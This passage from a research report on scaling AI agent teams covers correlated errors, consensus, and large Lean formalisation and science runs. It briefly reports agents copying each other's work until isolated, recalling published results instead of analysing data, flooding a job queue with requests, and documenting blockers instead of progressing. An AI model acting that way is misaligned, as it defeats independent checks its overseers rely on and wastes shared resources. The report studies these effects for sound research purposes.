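variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

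If the errors were independent, averaging n estimates would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent agents that would do as well as the N correlated ones:

effective number of agents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the same variance into two parts:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

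Adding agents shrinks the part divided by N, but ρσ² stays the same however many there are. The effective number can therefore never exceed 1/ρ:

| Error correlation (ρ) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### How strongly errors correlate

The value of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which Begin, Gho and colleagues gave copies of four small open models questions that each had one true and one false answer. The correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral and averaged 0.68, so ten copies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent agents. The correlation between the errors of different models was 0.40.

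Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama bet on the answers in a simulated market. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%). The correlation may be lower in research than in this study, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that errors can correlate even when copies answer independently, because some problems are harder than others. For example, a test might have 100 problems, each with one tempting wrong answer. Every copy has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 10% chance on the other 40, so a single copy solves 61 on average. If a hundred copies vote, they get the 60 easier problems right and the 40 harder ones wrong, which is slightly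 worse than one copy's average. The error correlation here is 0.73.

People's errors are also correlated, because some problems are harder than others, so the correlation between copies means little without a human figure for comparison. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people on judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven companies were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. On one dataset of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors were independent. Nine copies of one model would probably be equivalent to even fewer independent votes.

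However, the comparison favours people. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most common choice among 100 people, so people could never all be wrong together. Kohli also did not follow individual people from item to item, so the human figure comes from random draws from the pooled answers.

The values differ on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, while sixteen were equivalent to 4.7. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that sorted software packages were equivalent to only 1.6 independent models.

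Models' errors may become more correlated as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern among seven models making trading decisions. Both studies compare different models, so they don't show whether copies of one model also become more alike as the model improves.

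### Voting and reviewing

Suppose an author and a reviewer each get 20% of the claims in a paper wrong. The share that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 0.2. If their errors are independent, this is 4%, so the reviewer misses 4 of the author's 20 errors in every 100 claims. With a ρ of 0.68, it is 15%, and the reviewer misses 15 of the 20. A paper that has passed review by a copy of its author therefore deserves much less extra confidence than one that has passed independent review.

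Errors may be less correlated, though, when one copy reviews another's work, because the reviewer has a fresh context and instructions to look for faults. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes analysis code and another reviews it. Across ten published papers, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had called an invalid procedure a randomisation test. The system used two models, so differences between them may explain some of these catches.

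The harm that shared errors do to a vote depends on how many wrong answers are possible. On an open-ended calculation, 30 of 100 copies might reach the right number while the other 70 give dozens of different wrong ones. The right answer then wins with 30% of the votes, but it would lose if more than 30 copies gave the same wrong answer.

Multiple-choice questions limit how much wrong answers can differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

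### When one success is enough

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so someone who could recognise the right answer among theirs would have done far better than the vote. But random guessing could produce a similar figure. If each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Multiple choice therefore makes a poor test of repeated attempts. On a proof or a program, a guess has almost no chance of succeeding, and software can often tell whether an attempt has worked. The copies in the example with 100 problems do very differently once a perfect checker replaces the vote:

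| Copies | Solved by majority vote | Solved with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 60 | 86 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 |

With a checker that can recognize a correct answer, only one copy has to be right, rather than most of them as in a vote. On the harder problems, where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always does. By the formula for the effective number, these hundred copies are equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters, but with a checker they solve almost every problem.

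Similarity still reduces the number of problems the copies solve. With a checker, ten independent workers, each with a 61% chance on every problem, would solve practically all 100, compared with 86 for the copies. If the copies had no chance on the harder 40, even a million attempts would not solve any of them. Copies also waste attempts when they go straight to the same idea, as the separate agents run by Gao and colleagues did.

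The checker also has to be reliable. A proof checker leaves little room for error as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematicians intended, but software tests leave more. If a set of tests passes 1% of faulty programs and a hundred agents each submit a program with independent faults, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Shared errors matter most in the parts of research where no program can recognise the right answer, such as deciding what an unexpected result means or which question deserves a year of work.

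### The same choice at the same time

Copies with identical habits can get in each other's way even when none of them is wrong. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When agents were asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by following rays of light. The agents ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

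When copies all respond to a shortage in the same way, they can make it worse. When Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all be Claude, but still much less than people do.

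Copies can easily agree on things that have no right answer, such as a file format or a naming rule. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this with groups of up to 1,000 copies in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; a version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, randomly chosen agents saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

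Nearly all the models followed the same formula:

chance of choosing option A = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is A's lead, the number of agents choosing A minus the number choosing B, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 30 of 50 agents choose A, so m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time, about A's current share, so the lead doesn't tend to grow. With a β of 3.75, the value fitted to GPT-4 Turbo, the agent chooses A 82% of the time, and the group soon agrees.

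A group can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes impractical beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

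The claim that this exceeds human scale rests on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. No group of people did the same task. A thousand people could settle on A or B in seconds if one of them called out a letter. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

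The size limit may have more to do with how agents read a list than with social behaviour. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that agents recognise a three-to-one majority perfectly in a list of any length, but find a narrow majority harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had argued against such an explanation because the models' ability to count hardly changed with the length of the list. A harness that showed agents the totals could help test which explanation is right, and might also remove the limit.

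Models can follow the majority even when it is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies by De Marzo's group. In one, models compared the lengths of lines in pictures and were always right when working alone. When they read that other participants had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, especially if the others were described as scientists or judges rather than children or chatbots. In the other, groups of 50 agents settled on positions that their members did not favour individually. A few agents that never changed their position could change a whole group's position, and the change lasted after those agents left.

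Repeating a discussion among many copies may not reveal a mistake, because a second identical group will probably make it too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated copies that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Beyond a certain group size, which varied from 2 to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word, sometimes the one that individual copies liked less. In groups of six or more, copies of one Llama model reversed their individual preference between two words.

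In a simulated market built by Ross and colleagues, agreement among copies of one model made prices more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others. The copies traded alongside random traders while the true value of an asset changed. When the copies had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the copies' share of the market grew. When every copy read the same misleading commentary, prices became less accurate as that share grew. In markets with only copies, the error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders.

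### How independent are human researchers?

Human scientists read the same textbooks and journals, so their errors correlate too. Studies in which many teams analyse the same dataset give some idea of how much researchers vary. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would have agreed 56% of the time. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

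These studies do not give an error correlation, because nobody knows the right answers. Varied results also don't guarantee independent errors, since misleading referee data would have misled all 29 teams.

Several recent studies repeat the exercise with AI. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. The analyses reached conflicting conclusions, even after an AI auditor removed a third of them as invalid. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings on referees from their training instead of analysing the data, so their results couldn't count as independent replications.

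*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports results that may reflect the same problem. The model's estimates varied most on roughly the same studies as human reanalysts' estimates did, but they were closer to the originally published effects than to those the reanalysts found.

Gao and Xiao made the closest comparison with people. They modeled their study on a finance project in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about a stock market. That project took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. The AI version used 150 Claude agents on similar questions with different data, took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Like people, the agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices. For example, they found that trading volume grew by 6.1% a year when they measured it in dollars but fell by 4.6% when they counted shares.

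But the agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line by the same statistical method, and none used the relative-change method chosen by 58% of the human teams. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged this. Copies of one model could be nearly unanimous where different models disagreed. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency with one statistic, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. In a separate check, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents measured volume by counting shares. Someone who ran only those agents would probably not have noticed that the answer depended on how volume was defined.

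After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that converged on one kind of measure. Imitation seems to explain most of this drop. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

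*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is more favourable to copies. In a study of social policy, AI agents tried about three times as many ways of analysing the data as human teams had, and mostly reached similar estimates. The exception was a scale combining several survey questions. Both of the tested agents departed from human practice in the same direction, apparently because they built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams chose questions according to different theories.

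### Ways to make copies differ

The simplest way to make copies' errors less alike is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. In tests by Begin and colleagues, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the error correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, partly because the added randomness caused new errors, and accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

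Assigning roles had a similar effect at a lower cost. Giving ten copies roles such as sceptic and domain expert lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number of copies from 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A role can also change the conclusion without making it more likely to be right. Bertran and colleagues told some AI analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two groups, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

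Using different models usually helps more than using different roles. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared the two on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, with groups of 2 to 16 agents. All the agents ran on three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the agents voted, the results were:

| Agents differ in | Best accuracy at any group size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
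|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 16 |
| Role | 66.0% | 8 |
| Model | 71.5% | 4 |
| Both | 76.9% | 2 |

Two agents with different models and roles therefore did as well as sixteen identical ones, whether the agents voted or debated. Giving agents different roles added almost nothing to the best accuracy when they shared a model, but added about five points when their models also differed. Some of the gain may come from the choice of baseline, because the figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, and a mixed group could beat it partly by including the best of them.

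Kohli compared mixed panels with the best single model instead, and mixing no longer looked useful. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel of nine models that included it was right 77.7% of the time. On another, removing any one of six models made the panel more accurate. Adding weaker models can therefore lower a panel's accuracy, because they outvote the best model without contributing enough independent information. But a team working on a new problem may not know which model is best.

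In Kohli's main dataset, errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies (0.39) as between models from the same company (0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation among all nine from 0.39 to 0.46.

Giving agents separate evidence should remove errors that come from a shared source, such as the misleading commentary in the simulated market. It can't remove errors that come from the weights, and none of these studies measured how much it lowers the correlation between agents' errors. Agents may also undo the separation. In trial runs, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's work until the researchers isolated them. Separate evidence also recreates the hidden profile, which most models handle badly.

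Developers could instead change the training. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that makes a model more likely to give answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it would make a team's members more varied but less accurate. The more varied AI teams that Trammell expects would require training that makes copies differ without making them worse.

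## Reports of large agent teams on real research

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step is written out and follows from earlier ones. This makes it close to the perfect checker that would make up for copies' shared errors. That helps explain why several of the largest agent teams have worked on formalisation, the translation of known mathematics into a language like Lean. These teams had to divide an enormous job, keep track of it and make the parts fit, though they weren't looking for new theorems.

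### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the agents took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995. His proof runs to 129 pages and relies on a large body of earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had formalised before the agents began.

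The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean. If a line takes ten tokens, that is 130 million tokens, or 130 times what fits in one agent's context. No agent could have read the whole proof, let alone the notes and failed attempts around it.

Several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia.

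### How Prove2Me divides a proof

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that arise when agents edit a shared set of proof files. When an agent changes one lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it. Agents working on related files also interfere with each other's changes.

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent that can't prove a large theorem directly can post several smaller statements and prove that the theorem follows from them. Lean checks this proof immediately, even if nobody has proved the smaller statements yet. Any agent can then prove one of the smaller statements or split it further.

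Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A, B and C, and C follows from D and E. Four agents can work on A, B, D and E at the same time. The agent working on D needs D's statement but not the proofs of A and B or the text of T. When D and E have proofs, the platform marks C as proved, and when A and B also have proofs, it marks T as proved. These links form a dependency graph, which agents can search for open statements that are ready to work on.

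Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform, so nobody can break a finished proof by changing a statement it depends on. If a statement turns out to be false, an agent posts a disproof, and someone has to post a corrected version. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent disproved a lemma that another had relied on, and the other agent replaced it with a version with the missing condition added.

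The graph made limited context less of a problem. The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems, and the agents wrote about 200,000 tokens per theorem on average, which fits easily in one context. The graph also replaced many messages, because agents could look up what remained to be done instead of asking each other. They could search plain-language descriptions of earlier results to avoid proving something twice.

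The agents failed repeatedly, then succeeded after moving to a different harness, which is good evidence that poor coordination had limited them more than a lack of mathematical ability. But the comparison was not controlled, because the successful attempt built on work from the failed ones and Peng, who had helped design the platform, directed the run.

### How the agents caught mistakes

Lean rejects wrong proofs, but an agent can still spend hours trying to prove something false, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several of these checks. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after a general argument, and another found a counterexample by working through a specific case. That evening, an agent realised that it had approved a false statement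 after cancelling a function on the wrong side of an equation. It noticed the mistake only because another agent objected.

Copies with identical weights can therefore catch each other's mistakes, at least when they approach a problem in different ways. It is hard to tell how often they missed a mistake, because Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline. If every reviewer approved a false statement, the only sign might have been a task that no copy could finish.

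The agents sped up as they went, proving about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth, and most of the rest in the last five days. But two of the deepest parts of the argument remained unfinished until the final minute, when an agent proved the last open statement and the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved. Amdahl's law applies here too, because finishing other branches sooner would not have completed the proof any earlier.

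The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents also drew on human work, following a published version of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Two independent checking tools also accepted the proof.

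The agents avoided many conflicts by working separately, but they left a lot of duplication. By Claude's assessment, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. A fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Copying a lemma takes an agent far less effort than proving it, so these figures overstate the wasted work. But duplication makes a proof harder to maintain. After one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

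### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November 2026, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described how Anthropic had repeated the formalisation with a much larger team and without Prove2Me. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared store of code, where a grader checked them. Much else had changed as well:

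| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database and store of code |
| Supplied mathematics | Statement of the theorem | 60 statements to prove, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
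| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The larger team finished about nine times as fast because it needed only a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast. It produced about 19,000 tokens a second, compared with 6,300 in August.

Adding agents can directly explain only the faster writing. The better model and the supplied mathematics probably did more to reduce the number of tokens used, though less duplicated work may also have helped. If the August team had 50 agents, the team of a thousand was twenty times as large but wrote only three times as fast. Its agents averaged 19 tokens a second each. An agent writing continuously at 100 tokens a second would have produced about five times as much, so the agents may have spent most of the run on other things, such as running Lean or waiting for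 work.

A λ calculated from the two times would be 0.74 with 50 agents in August, or 0.63 with 30. Neither figure would reliably measure the effect of adding agents, because other things had also changed.

The supplied mathematics may have greatly reduced the need for coordination. The 60 statements are the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. The August agents had to divide up the proof themselves, whereas the thousand agents started with the high-level part of a plan. The 47 lemmas are few compared with the 29,511 theorems in the August proof, but they could have saved days if they included some of the slowest steps.

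The run still shows that a thousand agents can finish a hard, interconnected project with general-purpose tools. Claude Fable 5.2 may have needed less support from its harness than the earlier model, or the list of milestones may have replaced part of what Prove2Me did. Giving both models the same list and database would distinguish between these explanations.

Martin also mentions a hardware obstacle to larger teams. When about 100 agents shared one computer, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic therefore gave each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine. The interrupted runs provide little evidence of how well 100 agents work together, because hardware limits caused the interruptions.

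### The human project on the same theorem

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, funded from October 2024 to September 2029. The agents' 11 days are not directly comparable with those five years because the two projects have different aims. The goal of the funded phase at Imperial is to reduce the theorem to deep results that mathematicians already knew by the late 1980s. Those results are assumed for now, so this phase may not produce a complete proof.

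It also follows a more modern route, and its contributors write for other people to read and reuse. A person reviews every change, and the team adds results of general use to Mathlib. The agents proved only the special cases they needed. In the assessment Anthropic published, Claude wrote that the agents' proof would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical rules for new material. For example, more than 900 of its files exceed the limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two files in Mathlib itself.

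People spend much of their coordination time meeting those standards. By mid-2026, Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, because contributors have to agree on general definitions and reviewers have to understand each addition. The agents avoided most of that work by leaving duplicates in place and proving results only in the form they needed. A human team allowed to do the same would also have moved faster, though surely not fast enough to finish in 11 days.

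Whether the agents' result is as useful as the Imperial team's work depends on what people want from it. Buzzard told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on, since each layer of this one relies on the layers below. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem follows from the axioms can use the agents' proof today, but one who wants a general library or an explanation still needs much of what the Imperial team is writing.

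Neither project has a figure for team efficiency, because nobody measured what the agents or the mathematicians could do alone.

### A textbook formalised by 30,000 agents

Meta used many more agents on easier mathematics. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, in a week. The agents proved or defined all 340 of the book's main results and concepts. Far fewer than 30,000 ran at any one time. Each agent received a single task and stopped when it had finished or failed, so the total is closer to a count of short jobs than to the size of a team.

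The harness organized the agents like a software company. Some agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean, leaving the proofs blank, and others filled in the proofs. Maintenance agents took problems from a shared list. Two reviewers checked each proposed change, one for its mathematics and one for its code quality. Reviewers made up 45% of the agents but used only about 6% of the tokens.

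The records also show how much of the effort was lost:

| Outcome | Agents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged into the shared code | 3,490 | 20% |
| Stopped early, mostly because of restarts and technical faults | 6,120 | 52% |
| Blocked by another unfinished task | 4,668 | 10% |
| Ended without submitting a change | 14,192 | 9% |
| Failed after too many revisions or steps | 987 | 8% |
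| Approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |

Only a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose changes became part of the book's formalisation. Excluding agents that stopped early raises the share to 41%. These percentages don't measure the team's efficiency, because a single agent would also have made failed attempts, and because reviewers do useful work without submitting changes. But some of the losses clearly came from coordination. All changes had to pass through one queue, and by the time a change reached the front, other changes had often made it out of date.

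Gloeckle and colleagues found that agents could identify which tasks depended on which, and often wrote this down without being told to. The harness didn't use this information and kept relaunching agents on blocked tasks. Prove2Me's graph would have prevented much of this relaunching.

The agents also had trouble agreeing on definitions. Three of them separately defined the same kind of object, and an attempt to replace the three definitions with a shared one temporarily created a fourth. For a more complicated construction, the agents produced two definitions, each wrong in a different way. Agents that noticed a lemma was false because of these definitions wrote comments and gave counterexamples, but no agent fixed the definitions. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem avoided many such problems because Anthropic had supplied the definitions for the main statements.

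Under the harness's stricter rules, agents had to document what was blocking them. Some then recorded why another agent's task prevented progress instead of looking for a way forward, a problem familiar from human organisations. Gloeckle and colleagues call these agents "LLM bureaucrats". With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more work and followed different conventions.

People stepped in a few times. They changed instructions, added new roles and restarted the run. They had separate agents investigate what was delaying the remaining theorems and did not study the proofs themselves.

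The run cost an estimated $100,000, or about $200 a page. Gloeckle and colleagues say this is no more than the salaries of a team of experts, but they don't show how they estimated those salaries. If an expert costs $10,000 a month, $100,000 pays for ten months of work, so the agents were cheaper only if an expert formalises fewer than 50 pages a month. Gloeckle and colleagues also expect that a better harness could cut the cost to between a third and a tenth of this, even with the same model.

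### Thirty thousand agents, six or one

Much smaller teams have since produced similar amounts of Lean code. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, a branch of decision theory. The six agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days, compared with 130,000 lines in a week for Meta's agents. They used newer models and two consumer subscriptions, which cost about $400.

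The price difference isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because a flat subscription may cost less than the computing it pays for. The books also differed in difficulty. Chen and colleagues say that better models and a better harness could each explain how so few agents did so much, but that their data can't separate the two explanations.

Both papers mention that Josef Urban, a computer scientist, had one programming agent write about 130,000 lines formalising elementary topology in two weeks. Meta's agents wrote as many lines in half the time. By line count, hundreds of agents working at once were only twice as fast as one, but their lines were probably harder to write, since Meta's textbook is more advanced and its agents had to fit their work into Mathlib. Line count is also a poor measure of mathematics, since the later of the two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem is a seventh as long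 as the earlier one.

### Software, brain cells and fluid flow

Outside formal mathematics, the people running a team have to find or build another way to check its work. The sixteen agents that wrote a compiler for Carlini relied on tests, and he spent most of his effort on those tests and the rest of the environment the agents worked in. He gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that blocked any change that did this.

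The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build large programs, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations and mostly failed.

The sixteen agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed 16 days to write as much, and longer in practice because agents also spend time running tests. A single-agent version of the experiment would still be feasible.

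A biology project had a much simpler division of work. Scientists at PerturbAI and Scripps Research had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 agents running OpenAI's model GPT-Rosalind went through the results in 32 minutes. The exact number, 1,946, is almost the same as the number of genes, which suggests that each agent examined about one gene.

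If so, the agents had little to coordinate. One agent working through the genes at the same pace would have needed 43 days, and nearly 2,000 agents could share the work with almost no loss of efficiency. People could divide such a job in the same way. Looking for patterns across genes would be a harder test of teamwork, because the agents would have to combine their findings.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the results as leads for scientists to follow up. Experts judged a sample of the agents' reports without knowing where they came from. But only laboratory experiments can confirm the proposed explanations. The study also doesn't show a wider gain in scientific productivity (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 2026).

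OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the largest of these runs and was the hardest to divide into tasks in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would look like. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used a total of 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of agent time. Mathematicians outside the company then had to check the paper.

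The 2.7 million messages that Mollick mentions average 270 per agent, or about one every 20 minutes. That is a modest rate for each sender, but at 100 tokens a message, all the messages together would fill 270 contexts of a million tokens each. No agent could have read them all, so some agents probably repeated others' work, though that matters less on a problem where one success is enough.

### Failed runs and missing baselines

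Companies are more likely to announce that a team of agents found a proof than that it failed. Suppose ten laboratories each try a hard problem with a large team of agents, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Readers who saw only the announced success would greatly overestimate how reliable such teams are.

Anthropic and Meta were unusually open about failures, but their figures still understate how many tokens a success takes. The six billion tokens reported for Fermat's Last Theorem appear to cover only the run on Prove2Me, not the earlier attempts. If a laboratory uses six billion tokens on each of four attempts and one succeeds, the proof has taken 24 billion tokens in total.

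Unlike the equal-budget tests, none of these runs included a single agent with the same token budget for comparison. This comparison would take too long for the largest projects. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 231 days to produce the two billion tokens that the thousand agents wrote, and almost two years to produce the six billion from August. Researchers could instead give one of the 59 milestones to a single agent and to teams of various sizes. They could also run the same number of agents without letting them communicate, to see whether the agents gained anything from each other.

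Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, made that last comparison on smaller problems. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, teams whose agents shared a directory solved as many puzzles as groups of independent agents four times their size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In another test, agents tried to minimise the size of a program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best-known human solution.

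Independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or when progress was hard to measure. A team formalising mathematics in Lean can clearly measure its progress by counting accepted lemmas, but a team trying to explain what a gene does in the brain has no comparable measure until someone runs the experiment.

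## Direct comparisons of agent teams with human researchers

Researchers have compared AI with people at solving everyday problems creatively, checking published papers and making AI models safer. Separating coordination from ability requires scores for one person, a human team, one agent and an agent team, but none of these comparisons shows how well one person does the whole task alone.

### Creative ideas

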